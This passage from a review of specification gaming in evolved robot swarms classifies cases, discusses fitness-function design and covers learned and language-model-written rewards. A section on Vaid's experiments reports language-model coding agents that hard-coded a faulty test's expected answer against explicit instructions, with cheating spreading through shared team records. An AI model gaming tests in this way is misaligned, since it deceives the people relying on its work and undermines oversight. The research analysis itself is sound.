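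Krakovna and colleagues blame such results on the specification, not the learning algorithm. They treat the training environment as part of the specification, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts. By that standard, the NERO robots that walked up walls are a case of specification gaming.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases more finely. In some, the reward is flawed, and designers fix the problem by rewarding something else. In others, the reward is reasonable, but a gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the challenge, so designers fix the environment. The boundary is fuzzy because the reward and the environment specify the task together. For example, the spacing score for Reynolds's simulated flocks always allowed a flock to break up, but this became a problem only when Reynolds moved the flocks out of their walled space.

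*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a mathematical definition of reward hacking, a near-synonym of specification gaming. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward leads to poor results on the true reward. A substitute is "unhackable" if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward.

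Ramos and colleagues' neighbour-based flocking score fails this condition if the designers want a single flock. In the earlier example, one flock of eight and two flocks of four both scored 2.8, including 0.8 for closeness to neighbours. If the robots in the two small flocks move slightly closer together and score 0.85 for closeness, their total rises to 2.85. The two flocks then score higher than the single flock, even though they are a worse result for the designers.

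### Three tests

Most fitness functions have no pass mark, so it isn't obvious when a behaviour "satisfies" one. A motionless group may earn a respectable score while a moving group would earn far more. A case is specification gaming by a group if it passes three tests:

- Score: the behaviour scores at least as well as the intended behaviour would.
- Task: it leaves out an essential part of the intended task.
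- Group: several robots produce it together, and one robot could not.

A behaviour that scores poorly and doesn't do the task is a search failure, while one that scores well and does the task is a valid solution, even if it looks odd.

| Case | Scores as well as the intended behaviour? | Misses the task? | Needs a group? | Result and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rose, with a weight of 0.75 on compactness | No | Yes | Yes | Search failure: the one flock that evolved scored higher |
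| Motionless packs of ten robots | No | Yes | Yes | Search failure: a moving group would score higher even with half the cohesion |
| Motionless flock of boids | Yes | Yes | Partly | Specification failure: the formula had no term for speed, but each boid can stop by itself |
| Four-legged robots with cameras that walked without gathering | No | Yes | No | Search failure: a tight group would have scored higher |
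| Line of three robots with a reversing leader | Yes | No | Yes | Valid solution: the group travelled one metre together |
| Foragers that split into droppers and collectors | Yes | No | Yes | Valid solution: on a slope, dividing the work delivers more objects |
| Flock that split in two | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gaming by a group: two small flocks can earn as much as one large flock |
| Flock that circled before setting off | Yes | No | Yes | Valid solution: circling kept the swarm together |
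| Soccer players who all chased the ball, under the mixed score | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Unclear: nobody seems to have scored a better team with the same formula |
| Soccer robot that vibrated against the ball | Presumably | Yes | No | Gaming by one robot, if the story is accurate |
| Robots that never shared the charging station | No | Yes | No | Search failure: sharing scores 0.98, and these groups scored 0.22 or less |
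| Robots that gathered by way of the walls | Yes | No | Yes | Valid solution: the robots ended up together |
| Swarms rewarded for predicting their sensors | Varies | No set task | Often | Not classifiable: most of these runs had no intended task |
| Robots that spun in a corridor | Probably | Yes | No | Gaming by one robot: turning earned too much |
| Game robots that walked up walls | Presumably | Yes | No | Gaming by one robot, through a bug in the game engine |
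| Seekers that rode on boxes | Yes | Arguably | No | Gaming by one agent, through the physics of gripping |
| Milling that relied on missing friction | No task score | No set task | Yes | Simulator artefact: the search rewarded new behaviour, not success |
| Robots that steered a frisbee together | Yes | No | Yes | Valid solution: two robots could push it straighter than one |

Only the split flock clearly passes all three tests. The motionless boids come close, since a boid needs neighbours to earn its spacing points, but standing still takes no cooperation. The rose would pass in the runs that rewarded only compactness, but Baldassarre and colleagues meant those runs as a control. The table can't show how common gaming is among evolved swarms, because most of these cases became known for being unusual.

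The search failures differ from gaming, though they may look like it because the robots collect easy points and neglect the job. Krakovna and colleagues describe a case of gaming in the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, where designers gave an agent extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, to help it learn. The agent then drove in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again, because the extra reward had made circling the best-scoring behaviour. The charging robots' extra reward for saved energy was different, because sharing the station still scored best.

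The valid solutions are harder to separate from gaming. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped Lego block at one end and AlphaGo's Move 37 at the other. AlphaGo, a Go program, played that move against Lee Sedol in 2016; it astonished human experts and helped to win the game. They say there is no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution. The three-robot line is easy to call valid because Quinn and colleagues had stated the task beforehand and the robots did it. But the line moves at a sixth of the speed of a single robot, so somebody who needed the robots to arrive quickly, and had forgotten to put that in the formula, could reasonably call it gaming.

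### The swarm or the selection process

Even for the split flock, it is debatable whether the swarm or the selection process did the gaming. One can argue that the swarm did, because only the group has the strategy, or that the selection process did, because no robot contains any representation of the score. Wording in the literature varies in the same way. Krakovna and colleagues write about agents that exploit loopholes, while Lehman and colleagues usually write that evolution found them.

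Quinn and colleagues' tests on the three-robot line give some support to each view. The line stopped when the experimenters removed its rear robot, and the robots changed roles when rearranged, so no single robot could have held the strategy.

But these tests also count against the idea that the swarm was trying to score points. The two robots left behind stayed face to face, which earned nothing. They couldn't detect this, because the fitness function measured how far the group had moved from its starting point, and the robots couldn't sense that distance. If Quinn and colleagues had changed the fitness function after evolution ended, the robots would have behaved exactly as before.

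Some of the lines in Kaiser and Hamann's simulations largely re-formed after the researchers removed some of the robots, which makes those swarms better candidates for pursuing a goal. But the researchers never rewarded repair. The simplest explanation is that the rules that first formed the lines were still running and happened to form them again.

The split flock can be tested on paper, using its scoring formula. If one of two flocks of four were removed, the other would still earn 2.8 points, whereas a robot alone would earn only 1 point, for movement. The score therefore depends on having company, but neither flock adds to the other's score. The robots cooperate within each flock, and the split is just a lack of cooperation between flocks that the formula does not penalise.

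A strategy isn't necessarily a group strategy just because every member gets a high score. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary algorithm that repaired faulty computer programs by comparing their output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files. Because of the way the researchers had written the test, that program and all its competitors then received perfect scores, though the competitors had done nothing to bring this about.

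Changing the fitness function works through selection. When Ramos and colleagues began to score the swarm as a whole, the algorithm started copying different controllers, but the robots that had already evolved did not flock any better. Selection therefore favours controllers that exploit the loophole, and the swarm carries out the behaviour. "Gaming by a group" fairly describes that behaviour, which is all that Krakovna and colleagues' definition requires. The phrase is misleading if it suggests that the robots have noticed a difference between the score and the task. The selection process doesn't represent that difference either, since it only compares scores.

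### What the observer knows

Another difficulty with the group test is that observers may disagree about whether a group is doing anything together. Researchers had already argued that emergence, the appearance of group-level patterns from the interactions of the parts, depends on how finely and how widely the observer looks. In *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, Vega and Nowzari (2025) add that it also depends on what the observer knows about the system's inner workings.

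They illustrate this with six objects that move round a circle, evenly spaced and at the same speed. An observer who records only their positions can't tell which of these explanations is correct:

- The objects are parts of one rigid, rotating body. There is no emergence, since there is only one object.
- They are separate, but an outside force carries them round and they don't react to one another. Vega and Nowzari call this nominal emergence.
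- Each one senses whether another is in front of it and turns one way or the other. This is weak emergence, and the only case of the four that they would call a swarm.
- Each one runs a controller that somebody designed to produce a circle round a target. They class this as weak emergence too, but not as a swarm.

Removing one object would help to show whether the objects react to one another. If they do, the rest might change course, but if an outside force carries them round, they would continue as before. Quinn and colleagues learned in this way that the line needed its rear robot, which a video of the moving line would not have shown.

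An observer has to watch the whole swarm to see that the flock has split in two. Someone who watches only one of the small flocks sees nothing wrong, because its robots are close together and heading the same way. The neighbour-based score had the same limitation.

The classification can still be objective. Vega and Nowzari themselves think that people can discuss emergence objectively once they have stated their vantage point and what they know. People can check the score test with the formula, and they can remove a robot to see what changes. But the task test depends on what the designers wanted, which nobody can learn by watching the robots.

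### Robots that kept food to themselves

In all the clearest cases above, every robot in the group carried the same controller. If the robots differ and compete, the group can end up with a strategy that lowers its own score. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) evolved simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena 3 metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources glowed red, and robots could tell them apart only from close by. For every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see.

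Signalling at the food helped the colony, but the signaller could lose its place there because only eight robots fitted round the food at once. Floreano and colleagues compared colonies of identical robots with colonies of unrelated ones, and selection of the best colonies with selection of the best individuals. They evolved 20 populations for 500 generations under each of the four combinations. As a control, they repeated the experiment with the blue lights disabled.

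In three of the combinations, lights improved the colonies' performance by 7% to 17%. When the robots were unrelated and selection favoured the best individuals, performance was 4.7% lower with lights than without. These robots tended to shine their lights far from the food, and others were still attracted to them. Floreano and colleagues called this deceptive signalling.

In *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, Mitri (2009) revised that interpretation after a closer analysis, concluding that the robots were hiding information rather than sending false signals. At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they crowded round it, so most of the blue light came from there and robots evolved to approach blue light. This brought more competitors to the food, and selection then favoured robots that kept their lights off while eating. By the end, about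 61% of the robots never lit up near the food.

The robots never hid their light completely. As the light became a poorer guide to food, robots responded to it less. A robot that lit up while eating therefore lost less by doing so, and the evolutionary pressure to stay dark weakened. Mitri attributes the colonies' lower performance to the 2.3% of robots that reacted in extreme ways to blue light and scored close to zero. By Mitri's figures, however, those robots would lower the average by only about 2%, so they probably explain less than half of the loss.

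In their collection, Lehman and colleagues, including Mitri, still liken some of the robots to dishonest signallers in nature. They add that some lit up after finding food but hid the light by driving behind the food source. They cite a personal communication for this detail and don't say how many robots did it.

This was not gaming by a group, because the colony's score went down. The formula correctly measured food, but selection compared robots with their colony-mates when the colony needed them to help one another. Waibel and colleagues' mixed teams neglected the large tokens for the same reason. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states the general rule that a swarm does its task better the more closely each individual's interest matches the group's welfare.

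Floreano and colleagues' experiment also produced a search failure at the group level. Where identical robots evolved under colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations signalled at the food. The other eight signalled at the poison, which nearly always went with avoiding blue light. The food signallers averaged about 260 points and the poison signallers 197, yet none of the eight switched during the last 200 generations. Signalling at the poison was a local optimum, because a robot that changed its signal without a matching change in how the others responded would have broken the signalling system.

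### Cheating that spread between language models

Recent experiments with language models raise the question of group gaming in a different form. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes gaming that a model learns during training from gaming that it does afterwards, in use. The evolved robots' strategies all arose during selection, whereas Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied models whose weights no longer changed.

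Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned that wrong answer.

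In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the code their team-mates had submitted. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed them. The table shows how much the agents' behaviour depended on what they had seen. Its rows come from several experiments, all with the same model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
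|---|---|
| Only the task, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A record with an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

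Vaid traced the 33% cheating rate to the sentence about acceptance rather than to being in a team. Of the single agents that read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of the cheating may have had another cause, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest team-mates fail. The spread also depended heavily on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second one.

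By the three tests, these agents gamed the automatic check, but not as a group. A single agent could write the cheating code, which passed the visible tests without solving the problem. The cheating needed the group only to spread. Vaid's agents picked up the idea within a few rounds by reading one another's work, with no change to their weights. Among the robots, a successful strategy usually spread because an algorithm copied the controller into the next generation.

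Vaid's agents also had two specifications, a written rule and an automatic check, and the two conflicted. An agent that cheated satisfied the check but broke the rule, so it didn't satisfy the literal specification as a whole. The evolved robots had one specification, the fitness function, which is the only statement of the task that affects what evolves in a robot swarm. The robots never receive this function, and nobody had given them a written rule, so a robot in a split flock wasn't breaking one.

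The agents could read about the check, so changing how it was described could change what they did. The note about the audit did not change the cheating code, but it cut copying from 96% to 68% in a direct comparison. In another experiment, a warning from an honest team-mate reduced the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. No such message could have affected Quinn's robots or the split flock. The case for attributing the gaming to the agents themselves is therefore stronger than it is for the robots or the flock, although the agents' earlier training may have made them prone to it.

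How the agents used what they read is less certain. Vaid's main explanation is that they took acceptance as permission, and the experiments with labels support it. But the record also contained a method that worked. When single agents saw a cheat as a loose piece of code, with no team-mate or label attached, cheating rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Because the agents read the rule, they could also refuse to follow it. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model that Vaid tested, saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test in every one.

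## What a fitness function specifies and what it leaves out

Designers have to specify whatever they want from an evolved swarm through the fitness function or their other choices about the experiment. The function ranks group behaviours by giving each behaviour $b$ a score $F(b)$. If $F(a) = F(b)$, the two behaviours count as equally good, even if the designers would strongly prefer one.

When a fitness function gives two behaviours the same score, the tie is harmless if the designers don't care which one evolves. This was true of Quinn and colleagues' three robots, whose slow line scored as high as a faster team would have. The difference mattered for Ramos and colleagues, whose neighbour-based score was the same for one flock as for two. The formula alone doesn't show whether a tie is harmful, because that depends on what the designers want.

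Some selection rules use only the order of the scores. Leopardi and colleagues' algorithm drew two controllers and kept the better one, so squaring every controller's final score would not have changed which one it kept. If controllers are chosen as parents in proportion to their scores, the sizes of the scores matter too. A controller with 3 points is then 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with 2 points, and squaring the scores raises that to 2.25 times.

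The sizes also matter when a controller's fitness is an average over several trials. Suppose one controller scores 60 every time and another alternates between 100 and 10. The steady one has the higher average, 60 to 55. If the designer squares each trial's score before averaging, the erratic one comes out ahead, 5,050 to 3,600. Both formulas rank single trials identically, but squaring rewards reliability less.

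A controller's fitness can be written as

$$J(c) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[F(b(c, s, E, T))\big]$$

where $c$ is the controller, $s$ the starting positions, $E$ the robots' bodies, sensors and surroundings, and $T$ the length of the trial. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_s$ means an average over starting positions. Only $F$ states what the designers want, but changing any of the other terms can change which controller comes out on top. In a trial of one minute, Quinn's line could have covered little more than 60 cm, and a faster formation might have beaten it.

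The search algorithm isn't part of $J$, but it determines which high-scoring controllers researchers find. *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms* describes an earlier case in which researchers replaced the optimisation algorithm in a method for designing swarms, and the swarms performed better.

### One formula and 26 kinds of pattern

In *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs*, Giardini, Hardy and daCunha (2026) simulated 100 agents that moved at constant speed in a square world with joined edges. Each agent had a small neural network that received the positions of its nearest neighbours and determined how far it turned. The experiment varied the agents' limits, covering all 3,024 combinations of four fields of view, four limits on turning, nine numbers of neighbours and 21 levels of noise.

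The agents earned fitness for being close to their neighbours. Agent $i$'s score was the average over time of

$$\frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{j=1}^{\kappa}\frac{1}{|x_i - x_j|}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of neighbours and $|x_i - x_j|$ is the distance to neighbour $j$. The formula has no term for the agents' direction, the shape of the group or whether it travels. Yet the groups differed in all of these. Some were round and some elongated, some flowed in one direction and others stayed where they were. Giardini and colleagues sorted the results into 26 recurrent classes and labelled 762 runs, a quarter of the total, as disordered.

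The variety was greatest with six neighbours, with a little noise, and towards the extremes of the ranges for field of view and turning. The result for six neighbours is the hardest to interpret because the number of neighbours, $\kappa$, is also in the fitness formula. Changing it altered both what the agents could sense and what earned them fitness. An agent needs one close companion when $\kappa = 1$ and many when $\kappa = 9$. The other three limits provide cleaner evidence because, for any one value of $\kappa$, the formula stayed the same across 336 combinations of view, turning and noise.

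The experiment used one simulation for each combination, so some of the variety probably comes from chance rather than from the limits, as it did among the flocks, amoebas and roses. Closeness also did not entirely determine the scores, because the algorithm adjusted them to keep the controllers diverse.

Some of the order in the evolved groups didn't come from selection. Agents whose turning was closer to a simple weighted sum of their inputs formed more orderly neighbourhoods, and Giardini and colleagues found the same relation among random networks that had never evolved. A designer who sees an orderly swarm therefore can't assume that the fitness function produced the order.

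### How much of the solution the formula contains

Designers can reduce these other influences by writing a more detailed formula. *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics* (Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis, 2008) surveys experiments, mostly with single physical robots, and classifies their fitness functions by how much prior knowledge of the solution they contain. The first three columns of the table follow this scheme, and the last adds examples from evolved swarms.

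| Class | Prior knowledge | What earns fitness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Very high | Producing the known correct output for each input | None |
| Behavioural | High | Acting in a prescribed way | Díez and Aznar's points for each step forward |
| Functional incremental | Moderate to high | An easy skill first, then a harder one | Four-legged robots that learned to walk and then had to gather |
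| Tailored | Moderate | Partial or full success, often with prescribed actions | Compactness plus speed towards a light |
| Environmental incremental | Moderate | The same result in harder and harder surroundings | Andre and Teller's series of opponents |
| Competitive | Very low to moderate | Doing better than other evolving robots | Luke's goal difference |
| Aggregate | Very low | The final result alone | Counting the objects in a nest |

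Nelson and colleagues distinguish fitness terms that measure how a robot acts from terms that measure what it achieves. If a designer rewards a robot for turning whenever its front sensors detect something nearby, the robot evolves to turn, which may or may not keep it from hitting things. Even a term for partial success can contain a guess about the solution. Rewarding a robot for getting closer to a light assumes that closer is better, which is false in a building where the route to the light first leads away from it.

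Detailed formulas are popular because they ease the bootstrap problem, but each added term lowers the rank of solutions that the designer didn't have in mind. Suppose Quinn and colleagues had added a bonus of up to $w$ points, in proportion to the share of robots driving forwards. Their line, with its reversing leader, would have earned about $100 + 2w/3$. A clumsier team that scored 90 with all three robots driving forwards would have earned $90 + w$, outscoring the line for any $w$ above 30. A bonus that large might well have sped up the early generations, but it would have selected against the best strategy they found.

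For this reason, Nelson and colleagues think that really complex behaviour will need some form of aggregate score. They expect behavioural and incremental functions mainly to refine strategies that people have already designed. One experiment in their survey avoided the slow start by adding a second score. Teams of robots searched a maze for each other's home marker, and under the aggregate score they gained 1.5 points for a win and lost 0.5 for a draw and 1 for a loss. Only in generations when no controller could win a game, the algorithm instead scored teams on how far their robots travelled, with penalties for getting stuck.

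A designer can contribute a lot even when the formula is simple. In another experiment, a robot had to carry a peg out of an arena, and its score was the time left when it finished. It began training with the peg already in its gripper, then started with the peg right in front of it, and had to search for the peg only in the last stage. The researchers had to know how the job could be done to choose those stages. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that designers build such knowledge into sensors, surroundings and starting conditions, which their classification leaves out.

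The classification also measures how much a robot learned for itself, which is a researcher's concern. Someone who just needs a working swarm has no reason to withhold what they know about the task. Kuckling points out that people often know a fair amount and can supply it as ready-made software modules, which an algorithm then combines. Early results suggest that such swarms lose less performance when they move from simulation to real robots. The drawback is similar to that of a detailed formula, since the choice of modules limits which missions the swarm can carry out.

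### Specification or search aid

Researchers disagree about whether the fitness function defines the task or only helps to find a good swarm. Gharbi, Kuckling and colleagues (2023), in *Show me what you want*, call it part of the mission's formal specification. On this view, once the designer has specified the mission, no human may intervene and the algorithm's result is final. Kuckling calls this fully automatic design. In semi-automatic design, somebody watches the result, changes some settings and reruns the algorithm until the swarm is satisfactory.

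A fixed specification is worth insisting on because it lets researchers compare design methods by the same standard and makes human effort visible. Kuckling argues that semi-automatic design has much the same weakness as programming the robots by hand, because the outcome depends on how skilfully a person steers the process. If a team rewrites its fitness function ten times and publishes the tenth version, readers will credit the algorithm with work that the team did.

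In practice, however, most fitness functions are provisional. Nelson and colleagues report that designers write the two most common kinds, behavioural and tailored, by trial and error. The formulas often contain what look like repairs. A robot that had to visit three places in order got 1 point for each correct visit, and −30 if it only spun on the spot. Another team let its simulated robots settle before it began to measure distance, so that a robot couldn't score by falling over. Ramos and colleagues' term for movement was also a repair. They probably couldn't have avoided needing one, since people often discover that they want something only when they see a swarm without it.

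The case for revising the fitness function seems stronger to me as a description of how designers learn what they want. But revision leaves them without an independent test, because a function they have adjusted until they liked the result can't be evidence that the result is good.

One remedy is to judge the swarm by a measure that wasn't used to select it, as Díez and Aznar did when they counted the sectors their robots visited. Gharbi and colleagues propose a stricter version, in which two experts each write a function for the same mission. The algorithm uses one during design, and the other is used only for the final test. Designers can then revise the first function as often as they like. A loophole in one function is less likely to exist in the other, although both experts may still overlook the same problem.

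### Showing the robots where to end up

Another way to avoid writing a formula is to show the desired result and let an algorithm work out a score from it. Most earlier attempts with swarms needed a working swarm to imitate, so they were of little use to designers who didn't have one yet. Demo-Cho, a method by Gharbi and colleagues, needs only examples of where the robots should be at the end. The researchers gave it five such arrangements of 20 robots for each of four missions.

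Demo-Cho describes an arrangement by distances. For each robot, it records how near the robot is to every black or white patch on the floor and to its closest companion, using

$$\phi = 10^{-2x/d}$$

where $x$ is the distance and $d$ the diameter of the arena. The value is 1 at no distance and 0.1 at half the diameter. The score is a weighted sum of these values. Demo-Cho looks for weights that separate the examples from the swarms it has produced so far, designs a new swarm that scores well under those weights, and repeats this 50 times.

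In simulation, Demo-Cho's swarms did about as well as those from two methods that were given the original fitness functions. All three methods did worse on real robots, and Demo-Cho still did about as well as the other two. However, it was allowed 50 times as many simulations, because it had to find a fitness function as well as the swarm's behavior.

Demo-Cho moves the designer's assumptions into the list of distances and the choice of examples. It can't learn that robots should hurry, take a certain route or save energy, because the examples show only the robots' final arrangement. The original fitness function rewarded early arrival in two of the missions, but Demo-Cho's swarms did no worse in them, presumably because robots that reliably reach a place within three minutes tend to get there reasonably early.

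In the fourth mission, the robots had to spread out but keep off three black patches. The learned weights rewarded having a robot close to each patch. When a swarm covers the whole arena, each patch will usually have a robot nearby, so the examples probably taught this pattern unintentionally. The learned score is highest when the nearest robot is on the forbidden patch. Apart from two outliers, the swarms still performed satisfactorily by the original function. But three misplaced robots out of 20 would reduce coverage only slightly, so a good result by that function is weak evidence that Demo-Cho had learned to keep robots off the patches.

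### Asking a person what looks new

People can also judge swarms as they evolve. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, Mattson and Brown (2023) explored what a group of 24 simple simulated robots could do, without deciding beforehand what to look for. A person viewed pictures of the robots' paths and labelled each picture as a known kind of behaviour or a new one. A neural network learned from these labels which behaviours were alike, and novelty search used the network's measure of similarity.

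With two sensors per robot, the method found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours, compared with 5.1 for five measures that experts had written by hand. Part of that gain came from a filter that discarded unpromising controllers, since adding the same filter to the hand-written measures raised their average to 5.3. The human labels may also have contributed less than the overall gain suggests, because on a test of which behaviours were alike, the network was right 72.1% of the time before it had any labels and 74.3% with both the labels and the filter.

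Mattson and Brown removed the hand-written measures, but their method still depended on other decisions. The network's input was a single image of 50 by 50 pixels, showing only the last 160 of 1,200 time steps. The filter discarded robots that moved very slowly, stayed near their starting positions or didn't react to one another, on the assumption that they wouldn't do anything interesting. The researchers also chose how many groups to sort the results into. One rare behaviour, in which the robots circulate along a dented path, never appeared in the method's results, although searches using the hand-written measures occasionally found it.

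A follow-up, *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023), gave the person a more direct role. After each of 50 generations, the person saw the three most novel behaviours and saved any that seemed interesting. This produced an average of 16.66 behaviours over three trials, 28% more than a method in which the person chose which swarms to breed from. But the count depends on that person's judgement, and somebody else might have saved a different set.

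### Scores written by language models

Language models can now write the scoring formula from a description in ordinary words. Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue in *The End of Reward Engineering* that this will make hand-written rewards obsolete for groups of agents. Their main evidence is Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks and beat human experts on 83% of them. They concede that these advances mostly concern single agents, and that an instruction to "cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of the way or actively helping. "Stay together" is just as ambiguous. Both of Ramos and colleagues' flocking scores are reasonable translations of it, but one allows the flock to split.

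Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested the idea on pairs of agents that learned by reinforcement learning. In one task, two simulated cooks stood on opposite sides of a counter, and one had to pass ingredients across for the other to cook. They earned 20 points for each three-onion soup they delivered, and when this was the only reward, they learned nothing.

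The game's built-in extra rewards didn't help. They included 5 points for picking up any cooked soup, and in 150 test games the cooks delivered 407 soups, all of them invalid. Most contained a single onion. A language model then revised the rewards. When it penalised invalid soups, the cooks stopped making them but didn't make valid ones either, because the penalty didn't guide the search towards valid soups. The cooks began delivering valid soups once the model also rewarded both of them for each useful ingredient that went into the pot.

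The final version averaged 87.2 points per game, or between four and five valid soups. Human-written rewards averaged 65.6, and those from a procedure modelled on Eureka averaged 65.1. With twice as much training, the lead over the Eureka-style procedure shrank to about 5 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Urgun and Gungor also ran each search only once.

They then moved the supplier's share of the ingredient credit to the cook at the pot, without changing the pair's total. The return collapsed to 0.4 because the supplier stopped supplying. Both versions give any joint behaviour the same total reward, so they would be the same function if the team were scored as a whole. But these agents learned from their own rewards, so the division of credit mattered as much as the total.

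Urgun and Gungor chose between the language model's formulas by comparing points for valid deliveries, a measure of success that came from the game rather than the model. They also gave the model a diagnostic program, written for this task, that marked starting a valid recipe as good and starting an invalid one as bad. A similar model without that program scored only 37.3. Much of the designers' knowledge had therefore moved from the reward into the program that checked it.

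Other systems use a model to judge the behaviour directly. In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025), a user describes a behaviour in words, and fitness is a vision-language model's rating of how well the simulation matches the description. *An evolutionary model of animats with VLM-based subjective evaluation* (2026) considers using such models in place of human judges where nobody can write an explicit formula. The unstated assumptions then lie in the model's training data and in what a picture can show. Mattson and Brown note that a purely visual description would miss radio messages between robots, for example.

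*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) also automates the choice of goals after the first. A person writes the first description, and the algorithm evolves a simulation to match it. A model then processes a video of the result and generates the next description for the simulation to match.
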